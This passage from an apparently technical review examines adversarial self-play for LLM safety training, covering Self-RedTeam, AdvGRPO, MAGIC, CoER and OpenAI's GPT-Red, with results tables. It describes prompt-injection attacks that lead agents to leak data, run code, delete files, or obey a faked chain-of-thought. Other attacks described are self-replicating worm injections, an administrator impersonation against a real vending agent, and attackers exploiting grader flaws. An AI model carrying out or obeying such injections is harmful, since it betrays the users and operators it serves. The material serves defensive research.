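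The failure makes sense if one splits the entropy of the attacker's text into two parts. If each text uses exactly one tactic,

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{tactic}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{tactic})$$

An attacker can raise the total by increasing only the second term, finding more ways to word a thriller. Both remedies control unpredictability token by token, so neither ensures that the increase comes from the first term.

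### Why the two systems may differ

*Learning to Attack and Defend* attributes the collapse to GRPO, which reinforces the most successful attacks on each request. I doubt this is the main reason for the difference. Self-RedTeam uses REINFORCE++, which also reinforces successful attacks, and its attacker collapsed when the defender was fixed.

AdvGRPO first trains its attacker against a frozen model, so the attacks have probably become less varied before co-training begins. The attacker's reward also includes a score for following the strategy in its instructions, and the team did not try training with several different instructions. Self-RedTeam's attacker starts from the ordinary model and has to disguise both harmless and harmful seeds.

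Hidden reasoning may matter most for keeping attacks varied. AdvGRPO's co-trained attackers write the prompt directly, while Self-RedTeam's attacker first writes a hidden plan. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all the versions they compared, including the one with a fixed defender. A learning opponent was therefore not enough to preserve variety, and the two systems' results may not conflict. Sampling a plan first may help because it gives the attacker a separate chance to choose a different tactic, but Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. A fair comparison of the two systems would add hidden reasoning to AdvGRPO's co-training.

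### Variety and the defender's robustness

AdvGRPO's best defender matched AdvGame's on HarmBench, with 4.7% attack success. On DAN's role-play jailbreaks, attack success was 24.0% for AdvGRPO and 10.3% for AdvGame. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests the narrow attacks may explain this weakness. That is plausible, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

Self-RedTeam includes a case in which less varied attacks did not produce a weaker defender, at least on the WildJailbreak benchmark. Without the extra supervised training, removing hidden reasoning made attacks less varied but lowered attack success for three of the five models. The drop means little for the two Llama models, because they also refused about half of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious. Qwen2.5-3B, however, still complied with 89.2% of those harmless prompts without hidden reasoning, compared with 94.8%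 with it, while attack success was 31.6% without it and 51.0% with it.

The strength of the attacks matters too. When AdvGRPO's attacker started co-training without its earlier practice, the defender usually won easily and had little to learn from. Average attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, although results varied greatly between the three runs. So a strong but narrow attacker may be more useful than a weak but varied one. The remaining remedies try to make the attacker both strong and varied.

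### Starting from varied examples

An attacker can't earn reward for a tactic it never tries. Supervised training on successful attacks can introduce more tactics before the game starts, as *MAGIC* does with its 20 disguises for each request. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also starts with supervised training, for an attacker that writes indirect prompt injections. Two large language models attacked the untrained defender, and the attacker learned to imitate 3,995 conversations in which those models had succeeded.

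The warm start raised the attacker's success rate against the original model from 38.8% to 49.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65.7%. These figures count only runs in which an injection reached the agent, and they measure the strength of the attacks. The evidence for variety consists of plots of the attacks' embeddings, and no comparison isolates the warm start's effect.

In the earlier formula, a warm start changes the ratio between the tactics' initial probabilities but not the exponential factor, so reinforcement learning can narrow the range of attacks again. A warm start is therefore most useful for tactics that the attacker would otherwise never find.

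### Replaying past failures

Another approach is to keep old cases and train on them again. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds this to Safety Self-Play, a system in which the attacker and defender share weights. A judge scores each response, and these scores determine a reward between 0 and 1 for each role. The system stores the harmful request the attacker was trying to disguise if the attacker does badly, and the attack itself if the defender does badly.

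Each stored case $i$ gets a priority:

$$\text{priority}_i = (1-\bar r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the role's latest reward on the case, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has replayed it, $N$ is now the number of cases in the pool and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term raises the priority of hard cases, and the second raises the priority of cases the system has rarely replayed. With 1,000 cases and $c = 1$, an attack that still defeats the defender completely (a reward of 1) but has been replayed eight times gets a priority of 1.88. An attack with a reward of 0.5 and no replays gets 3.13, so the system chooses it first.

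On Qwen2.5-7B, average attack success over six attack methods was 2.0% for the full system, 4.2% without the priority formula and 5.1% without replay. It was 77.7% with no defence, so replay added little to what the rest of the training achieved. On a Mistral model, attack success was slightly lower without the formula for three of the six methods. Small differences deserve little weight, since the paper reports both 5.1% and 10.1% for what appears to be the same test of another model.

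Wang and colleagues also claim that self-play is enough to diversify the attacker's strategies. Their attacker scored between 0.95 and 0.97 for variety, about the same as Jailbreak-R1, an attacker whose training explicitly rewards variety. But the score measures only word overlap, so an attacker that wrote nothing but thrillers might score just as well if it worded each one differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting requests and the creativity of the base model still limit the range of attacks.

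Another weakness of replay in this design is that the system deletes a case once the defender's reward on it passes a threshold. If the defender later forgets how to handle that attack, replaying the pool won't expose the failure, and the attacker has to discover the attack again.

### Cycling and old opponents

Forgetting can turn into a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player that always trains to beat its latest opponent learns paper against rock, scissors against paper and then rock against scissors. Each version beats the opponent it trained against, so training appears to progress steadily, but the player ends up where it started.

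The same could happen to a defender. Suppose it learns to refuse requests presented as part of a novel, so the attacker switches to the maintenance disguise. Most of the fictional prompts left in training are then harmless, and refusing them lowers the defender's reward. So it learns to answer fictional requests again, and the attacker can go back to using novels.

Fictitious self-play is an older remedy in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past strategies. It follows the rule from the matching pennies example and uses reinforcement learning to find each reply. In rock-paper-scissors, if the record contains one rock and one paper, the best reply is paper, which beats rock and draws with paper. Scissors becomes the best reply only when paper outnumbers rock by more than two to one. As the record grows, the best reply changes less often, and the player's overall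 mix approaches one third of each move.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, cite a 2015 proof that this kind of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium if reinforcement learning eventually finds the best reply. They add that a deep network may never find that reply, because training gets stuck or the network can't represent it. Keeping every past version of a large language model would also take a lot of storage.

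CoER keeps up to four frozen earlier versions of each role at a time. Of the training runs that contain attacks, 40% pair the current attacker with the current defender, 25% pair an old attacker with the current defender, 25% pair the current attacker with an old defender, and 10% use fixed attack templates. Old attackers expose the defender to earlier attacks again, while old defenders require the attacker to work against more than one style of defence.

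The direct gain from keeping old opponents was small. On 1,187 test cases with an attacker that adapts during the task, attack success was 41.3% for the original model, 28.1% after co-training without old opponents, and 25.8% after co-training with them. In a separate comparison, the agent completed its task without falling for an attack 51.7% of the time with no old opponents, 52.2% or 52.7% with old versions of only one role, and 54.1% with old versions of both. The pattern is encouraging, but it comes from single training runs, and differences this small could be due to chance.

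Keeping old opponents preserves variety only if they differed to begin with, and CoER's way of choosing them may reduce that variety. It favours versions that earned high rewards, so an unusual attacker with a modest success rate can lose its place to several strong ones that use the same tactic.

Old attackers proved more useful as a source of training examples. After co-training, Zhang and colleagues had stronger models complete tasks while the saved attackers tried to mislead them, then trained the defender to imitate the successful runs. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 0.2%. In a matched comparison, attack success was 9.0% when the examples came from tasks with fixed attacks and 0.25% when they came from tasks with the saved attackers.

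The test attacker came from the same co-training process as the saved attackers, which probably favours the second method. Zhang and colleagues also froze the finished defender and continued training an attacker against it, and the attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%. That attacker also began from a checkpoint of the co-training run, so it may have missed the same weaknesses in the defender as the earlier attackers did.

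### Populations of opponents

A defender can also face several current opponents that learn separately. Czempin and Gleave tested this in two simple games before the recent work on language models. Their defender trained against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the defender, so the total training was $n+1$ times the defender's own. Czempin and Gleave then froze the defender and trained new adversaries against it.

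In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with a beam. Newly trained adversaries overtook defenders from ordinary self-play after fewer than 15 million steps on average, although those defenders had trained for 25 million. Against defenders that had trained with 80 opponents, adversaries needed almost twice as many steps. The gain was small for 81 times the computation, and adversaries that kept training eventually beat these defenders too. Some defenders were also robust after ordinary self-play alone.

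The other game, Simple Push, gave a better result. One player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. Czempin and Gleave added a channel for meaningless messages, because without it they found no successful adversary even against players trained by ordinary self-play. Training against two opponents made the player who doesn't know the target much more robust, and training against 16 brought no clear further improvement. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows many more variations.

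That explanation fits a simple calculation. If each opponent independently settles on a given tactic with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ opponents uses it is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With two opponents, the chance that at least one finds a tactic is 75% if $q = 0.5$ but only about 10% if $q = 0.05$. For the rarer tactic, 16 opponents raise the chance to 56% and 80 raise it to 98%. Random starting weights are therefore an inefficient way to find rare tactics, and language models probably have many of them. A population can also vary the defenders, as GPT-Red does by training one attacker against many of them. Or it can grow over time, as when Go programs train against a series of new adversaries.

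Czempin and Gleave ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if training made them as different from one another as possible. *Learning to Attack and Defend* similarly proposes rewarding a single attacker for using tactics that differ from those in its recent attacks. Unlike the entropy bonus, this reward would act directly on the choice of tactic. It would need a reliable way to tell a new tactic from a new wording, because training would also reward the attacker for exploiting any mistakes in that distinction.

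## GPT-Red and self-play at production scale

OpenAI had already built an attacker with a reward of this kind. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to generate a series of attacks, with its earlier attempts as input. They rewarded it for attacks that succeeded and also differed from the earlier ones in style or tactics. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to search for weaknesses in the web-browsing agent of ChatGPT Atlas.

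GPT-Red followed in July 2026. It relies on a varied population of defenders to keep its attacks diverse. Wallace and colleagues trained it with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its production models, and they call this the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its commercial GPT-5.6 models.

### GPT-Red's opponents

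GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. In the general description of the algorithm, the defenders learn at the same time as the attacker, but in the description of the final run, the opponents are "a suite of past defender models" up to and including GPT-5.5. These could both be true if the defenders started as past models and kept learning, but the paper leaves this unclear. Since the suite included GPT-5.5, GPT-Red and at least one opponent started from the same weights. Training against that opponent is the closest the system comes to strict self-play, and the rest is co-training with a population.

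GPT-5.6 did not take part in this game. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), GPT-Red generated attacks for GPT-5.6 after GPT-Red's training had finished, so GPT-Red's weights no longer changed in response to the new model's defences. The attacker and the production models still adapt to each other over successive releases, because attacks from one version of the attacker help train the next production model, and a stronger attacker then trains against that model. OpenAI had been doing this with weaker precursors of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

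OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that its skill at attacking doesn't reach the public. The academic comparisons leave out this practical argument for giving the attacker and defender separate weights. If one network learned both roles, releasing it would also release the attacker's skills.

### What the attacker controls

Most of GPT-Red's training concerns prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare quotes from several suppliers, and the agent opens an email containing one of the quotes. GPT-Red can rewrite the body of that email, but not the user's request, the email software or the file that holds the user's standing instructions. In general, it can change a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. Its goal might be to make the agent send out simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

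GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. It can also test drafts with a tool that inserts each one into the defender's task, runs the defender and returns the result, often with a judge's feedback and the defender's token probabilities. Wallace and colleagues describe this as black-box access because the attacker has no access to the weights. The access is still generous, since few outsiders could rerun a victim's exact task repeatedly or read the token probabilities.

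The attacker also has a terminal, so it can write programs that try many variants of an attack at once. In one example, it recovered a secret four-digit number by dividing the possibilities into groups and narrowing them down with each query.

Wallace and colleagues used an ordinary prompted model as the attacker to test whether revising attacks helps. For the same number of queries, it succeeded more often when it could read the results of its earlier attempts than when it made independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

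OpenAI made the training tasks by converting tasks it already used to teach its models to browse, use email and calendars, call functions and write code. This helps the method scale, because every new task that teaches an agent a skill can also become a robustness task. In some tasks the attack has to be an image, such as a scanned document or an advertisement on a web page. An image that replaces a document has to preserve the facts the agent needs for the user's request.

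Training also includes direct injections, in which the attacker writes one low-priority message that conflicts with a rule in a higher-priority message. A smaller share of training covers jailbreaks.

### One round of the game

Each round has seven steps:

1. The system picks a task, including a conversation and the initial state of the files, and a defender from the population.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve, and gives the attacker the information that the threat model allows.
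3. The attacker writes drafts, tests them on the defender and submits a final version. The system discards the practice exchanges.
4. Programs and language models check that the final attack is legitimate. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The system inserts the attack at the chosen place and lets the defender continue from there.
6. It calculates a reward for each player.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

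The system discards the practice exchanges, so the defender trains only on the attack that GPT-Red selects for submission. This gives the defender harder examples than the single, unrevised rewording that Self-RedTeam's attacker produces.

Step 4 checks validity because an attacker can often win by cheating, for instance by producing a tool response in a format that the real tool could never return. The checks can require a particular format or limit the length. For jailbreaks, they also reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have. Jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation are rejected too, because the answer would give the user nothing new.

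In the agent tasks the rewards are usually asymmetric. The attacker earns reward if the agent carries out the injected instruction, and the defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Both fail if the agent notices something suspicious in the supplier's email and gives up on the comparison. The reward therefore discourages the agent from stopping work at the first sign of trouble, much as Self-RedTeam's refusal term discourages a chatbot from refusing everything. It also avoids the flaw that Paulus and colleagues saw in zero-sum rewards, which credit the attacker for merely confusing the agent.

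Many of these outcomes are easier to judge than the harmfulness of a chatbot's answer. In the direct-injection tasks, a program can check whether a secret number appeared in the output or whether the output had the required format. But the attackers learned to exploit these checks. One family of attacks uses unusual requests that expose an ambiguity in the rule, so the program counts a reasonable response as a violation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes later versions of these tasks with less ambiguous grading. Some attacks in the earlier experiments therefore probably succeeded because of faults in the grading, not in the defender.

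### Why one defender was not enough

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders, especially ones that were highly robust to different types of attack, fixed this. No single tactic then works on all of them, so the attacker has to find each one's vulnerabilities.

OpenAI could use models with different training histories. This seems a better source of variety than the random starting weights in Czempin and Gleave's populations, and it takes little extra work because OpenAI already has such models.

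To check whether attacks were specialized to particular defenders, Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks found for each one against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adjusted to its target. This failure is weaker evidence of varied tactics, because two versions of the same tactic can also fail to transfer if each depends on exact wording. Wallace and colleagues also read through GPT-Red's attacks and found them diverse, but they don't report a count of tactics like the one for Self-RedTeam.

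### Trained attackers against frozen ones

The most useful experiment for judging self-play is a smaller one on direct injections. Wallace and colleagues trained a small model from the GPT-5 series to defend against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model that wrote attacks from instructions, the same kind of model with the tool for testing and revising drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker became robust fastest and ended up the most robust to held-out attacks.

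Even the frozen attackers kept producing new attacks, and the one with the tool could adjust to the current defender within each task, so the additional gain came from updating the attacker's weights. The experiment does not compare self-play with fixed adversarial data.

The held-out attacks may favour self-play, however. The version of the score that Wallace and colleagues describe for GPT-5.6 averages six benchmarks, and five of them consist of attacks from OpenAI's own attackers. Four of these use only trained attackers, and the fifth mixes trained and frozen ones. Only the sixth uses attacks written by people, who were playing an online game about stealing passwords. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the model-written benchmarks are closer to what their training procedure produces. A defender that had practised against a trained attacker would therefore have an advantage on most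 of the benchmarks.

During training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override the rules appeared early, and more elaborate attacks came later. These included fake chain-of-thought, in which the injected text imitates the defender's private reasoning and the defender mistakes it for its own.

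These ups and downs could also come from the cycling described earlier, so Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers almost always did better against every version of the defender, including the early ones, so the attacker was not cycling. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others, and they were more likely to settle on a few strategies. Liu and colleagues saw the same narrowing when they trained their attacker against a fixed defender.

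### GPT-Red against people and real systems

To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, Wallace and colleagues recreated the scenarios of a public competition from late 2025 in which people wrote indirect injections. The target was GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while people did so in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

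Part of this gap seems to come from automated search rather than self-play. GPT-5.5, which had no attack training, roughly matched the human result when it could make only one attack, and did considerably better when it could test drafts on the defender. GPT-Red did better still, which suggests that training explains the rest of the gap. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

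A second test used ten data-theft scenarios against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 could choose which scenario to attack next and use what they learned in earlier ones. Over three runs each, the two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

The third target was an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office as a small business. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent by impersonating an administrator. It achieved all three of its goals: getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order. This is only one system, and the simulation closely resembled it, but the attack worked outside the laboratory.

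These results are evidence about the attacker. A strong attacker is a useful test of a defender and a promising source of training data, but the results do not establish whether a production model benefits from that data.

### What GPT-5.6 learned

Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked against another model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one dataset in each area, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks, in which an agent edits files and runs programs. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 resisted the attacks.

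| Test | New to GPT-5.6 | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's stronger attacks, withheld datasets and agentic coding | Stronger attacks, new tasks or a new area of work | From just over 50% to 89% |
| GPT-Red on the competition scenarios, with drafts and revision | The scenarios, but not the attacker | Over 96% |
| Human attacks from the same competition | The source of the attacks | 100%, after a correction for one grading error |
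| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Individual attacks, but not the category | 95.9% |

The low scores in the top row are probably the most informative. Wallace and colleagues made these tests difficult by selecting attacks that had already worked on other models. GPT-5.6 had trained on weaker attacks and other tasks, and a good part of what it learned carried over. But it still failed on a large share of the attacks in the hardest test, where it scored "over 50%".

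The perfect score on human attacks is less impressive than it looks. Competitors wrote these attacks in 2025 for older models, and Wallace and colleagues replayed them unchanged, so the competitors could not try something else when GPT-5.6 resisted an attack.

GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the fake chain-of-thought attacks, so the improvement on them is very large. It shows that training can fix a known vulnerability, which is useful to a company that has one. However, GPT-Red and its precursors used this category of attack, so the result provides little evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists attack methods it had never encountered.

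OpenAI also reports that the training did not reduce general capabilities and that the model's robustness does not come from refusing legitimate requests. The announcement gives no scores for this, although over-refusal is the most obvious way the training could go wrong.

### How much of the gain is due to GPT-Red?

GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in far more than its exposure to GPT-Red. The scores in OpenAI's system card, which show the percentage of known injection attacks that each model resisted, give an idea of the problem.

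| Model | Attacks through connected services, such as email | Stronger attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 91.0 |

Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Nearly all the improvement in the middle column came with GPT-5.2. If OpenAI first used a precursor of GPT-Red for GPT-5.3, as the announcement says, something else produced that improvement. If the paper is right, an early and much smaller attacker may have contributed. The steady rise in the last column fits better with increasingly strong attackers, but other parts of the training also changed with each release.

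GPT-Red trained less on jailbreaks than on injections. GPT-5.6 Sol improved against injections, but in OpenAI's tests it resisted multi-turn jailbreaks only about as well as its predecessors did. This pattern supports the view that GPT-Red's attacks helped, but it also suggests that the robustness did not spread far beyond them. The evidence is rough because OpenAI was still revising the jailbreak test and describes its results as directional.

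Wallace and colleagues list multi-turn attacks, images and jailbreaks as the areas in which GPT-Red needs more training.

### Results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued the programme with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks and on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public competitions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports GPT-5.6 Sol's results on GPT-Red's direct and indirect attacks. All figures are attack success rates.

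| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct injections, per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the success rate fell by a factor of 18 on GPT-Red's indirect attacks and about three on Gray Swan's attacks. The two tests count success differently, which explains some of the difference. The earlier formula for the chance that at least one of several opponents finds a tactic also works for repeated attempts. With 15 independent attempts, GPT-Red's success rates would become 44% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% against Astra, still a 14-fold reduction. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so this conversion is rough. Still, Astra seems to have improved much more against the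 attacker whose methods shaped its training than against attacks from elsewhere. Another possible reason for the difference is that Gray Swan's collection contains selected attacks that are hard for any model to resist.

The Gray Swan result is better evidence of general robustness because the attacks did not come from OpenAI's attacker. But the attacks are a fixed collection from earlier in 2026, so nobody adapted them to Astra. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the model's own training may not explain the whole reduction.

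Low success rates can be less reassuring than they sound. By the same formula, an attacker with a 0.21% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts about 19% of the time. Anyone who can put text on a web page or send an email can easily make many attempts. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

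Astra also resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and the multi-turn test used attackers quite different from those in training. This is good evidence that the gains carried over to new attackers, but OpenAI attributes the gains to new training techniques in general, so GPT-Red's share is unknown.

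### A new goal for the attacker

In September 2026 OpenAI described an attack it calls a self-replicating prompt injection. The injected text makes an agent copy it into the agent's own emails or files, where other agents may read it, so it spreads like a computer worm. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI found such attacks in June, during the adversarial training of GPT-5.6. OpenAI has since added self-replication to the attacker's goals for training future models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) adds that OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tools.

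Self-play can search for new ways to reach a goal, but in this system a person still has to think of the goal. In this episode, OpenAI's researchers specified that the injection had to make the model repeat it, and the trained attacker worked out how. Some of the examples did not need GPT-Red-style training. In a test where the injection spread through workplace messages, an ordinary GPT-5.5 working as a coding agent found the attack.

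### What outsiders can check

OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, its training tasks, or most of its attacks, so outside researchers can't repeat the training or check how closely a test attack resembles something in the training data. They can attack the models that OpenAI sells, as Gray Swan did, to test the claim that these models resist injections better than those of 2025. It is much harder for them to check whether self-play is the reason.

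OpenAI has not published a comparison of GPT-5.6 with an otherwise identical model trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Training a second full-size model would be expensive, but OpenAI could run the comparison on a smaller model and publish the results on attacks from several outside sources. The experiment with frozen and trained attackers comes closest, but it covers one small defender and only direct injections, while most of the danger to agents comes from indirect ones.

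The scores also depend on which attacker does the testing. GPT-Red can revise its attacks during a test, but it was never trained against GPT-5.6, which was itself trained on GPT-Red's attacks. This makes GPT-Red a much easier opponent than a new attacker would be. Astra's indirect and direct injection scores come from the same evaluations, so they have the same weakness.

GPT-5.5 had trained on attacks from a precursor of GPT-Red, and it resisted every known attack in OpenAI's test of connected services. But GPT-Red then trained against GPT-5.5 and found attacks that worked.

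## Gains over training on fixed adversarial data

Three academic groups have compared defenders trained against a changing opponent with defenders trained on a fixed set of attacks, or have made a similar comparison. OpenAI's small experiment with trained and frozen attackers did not include a defender trained on a fixed set. Training against a changing opponent generally produces a better defender, but the gain is smaller than comparisons with untrained models suggest. In one case, the defender makes fewer needless refusals, but more attacks succeed.

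### What a fair comparison needs

A defender's score against its training opponent is a poor measure of how good it is. In robotics, an air-hockey agent trained against one fixed opponent beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, but lost 0.7 to 14.3 against an agent trained through self-play.

Liu and colleagues trained a defender on fixed prompts, with no attacker. It soon gave harmless responses to nearly all of its training prompts, but did worse than the self-play defender on most outside benchmarks. So a fair comparison has to test both defenders on the same prompts, which neither has trained on. The defenders should also start from the same model and have the same seed prompts, judge and number of updates, because differences in any of these could otherwise explain the result.

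Evaluations need to report refusals of harmless requests alongside attack success, as another test by Liu and colleagues shows. They tried LLM-LAT, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations. LLM-LAT removed nearly all harmful behaviour from Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Self-RedTeam, the share was about 95%.

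The measured gain from self-play also depends on what the fixed dataset contains. Training against a learning attacker exposes the defender to disguised requests as well as plain ones, keeps supplying new disguises, and adapts them to what the defender has learned. Only the adaptation requires a learning attacker, because a fixed dataset can contain disguised requests and a frozen attacker can keep writing new ones. If the baseline defender trains only on plain requests, the measured gain combines all three benefits.

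### Self-RedTeam against fixed prompts

Self-RedTeam's gains over the original models are large. Liu and colleagues used nine measures of how well a model resists harmful requests. The three Qwen2.5 models improved on all nine and Llama-3.1-8B on eight, with average relative improvements of 33% to 45%. The largest percentage improvements are often the least informative. For example, attack success against Qwen2.5-14B on WildGuardTest's plain harmful requests fell only from 2.2% to zero, which counts as a 100% improvement.

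The Llama variant without refusal behaviour had much more room to improve. Attack success on HarmBench's plain requests fell from 74.7% to 4.8%. However, the model also answered fewer of the harmless prompts that look suspicious, 80.6% compared with 99.2% before.

Some of this improvement would have come from any safety training, and the defender trained on fixed prompts shows how much. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, in percent. The first four result columns are attack success rates on disguised requests, and the last is the share of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

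| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 16.9 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 99.2 |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 98.3 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 95.5 |
| Fixed prompts, with supervised training | 50.5 | 12.2 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 98.8 |
| Self-play, with supervised training | 37.2 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 10.6 | 96.9 |

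Without the extra supervised training, self-play was clearly better than training on fixed adversarial data on all four attack benchmarks. Adding the supervised training reduced the advantage on WildJailbreak from 24 to 13 points and eliminated it on DAN. The supervised examples contain no attacks, so they may have undone part of what self-play had taught. The results with supervised training are more relevant to a model that people will use, because the model converses much worse without it.

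The same pattern appears at other sizes. This table covers only the versions with supervised training. The fourth column of figures shows the share of self-play's total reduction in WildJailbreak attack success that training on the fixed prompts achieved without an attacker.

| Model | WildJailbreak, untrained | Fixed prompts | Self-play | Share achieved by fixed prompts | DAN, fixed prompts | DAN, self-play |
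|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 65% | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 79% | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 64% | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 90% | 23.0 | 23.9 |

Fixed prompts therefore account for most of the improvement on WildJailbreak and all of it on DAN. DAN has only 300 test prompts, so a true difference of several points could go undetected, but self-play did slightly worse in all four comparisons. Without supervised training, self-play did better on DAN for the Qwen models but worse for Llama, where attack success was 19.7% with fixed prompts and 24.6% with self-play.

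Self-play also made the defenders a little more cautious. In all eight comparisons on these four models, with and without supervised training, the self-play defender answered fewer suspicious-looking harmless prompts. The drop was usually small. For Qwen2.5-14B with supervised training, self-play prevented 13 harmful answers per 100 disguised harmful requests and added two refusals per 100 disguised harmless ones. For Llama without supervised training, it prevented about 20 harmful answers and added ten refusals.

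Liu and colleagues also compared eight checkpoints from each method on the Llama variant without refusal behaviour. Self-play with supervised training scored better on safety and chat than fixed prompts with supervised training, and its scores varied less. Its advantage on that model is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky choice of checkpoint.

### Were the fixed prompts attacks?

The baseline defender in Liu and colleagues' study appears to have trained only on plain requests, although they describe its training data as "static attack datasets". In their appendix, they mention only seeds from WildJailbreak's plain harmful and plain harmless sections, and a rewording step that applies only when an attacker takes part. They kept WildJailbreak's ready-made disguised prompts for testing.

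If so, the ablation compares self-play with ordinary safety training, and some of self-play's advantage may come just from showing the defender disguised requests. A stronger baseline would be a model trained on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless, and tested on other benchmarks. That baseline might well close part of the 13-point gap.

The training seeds and the test prompts on which self-play's advantage is largest both come from WildJailbreak. Its makers created the disguised prompts by applying tactics from real chatbot conversations to requests like the seeds. The defenders therefore train on the same kinds of request that appear in disguise in the test, and mainly the disguises are new. Both defenders benefit from this, so the comparison is still fair, but an advantage of this size may not carry over to prompts from other sources. For Qwen2.5-7B with supervised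 training, self-play's advantage was 7.7 points on WildJailbreak and 2.3 on WildGuardTest. On HarmBench's disguised requests, self-play was slightly behind, at 16.1% against 15.9%.

### Fewer refusals in MAGIC

The ablation in *MAGIC* gives different results. It compares five versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In one, there was no game, and the defender learned from plain requests without any rewording. In another, the attacker kept writing new prompts but its weights were frozen. All figures are percentages.

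| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | Suspicious-looking harmless prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| No game | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Attacker without the warm-up | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 28.2 |
| Full game | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

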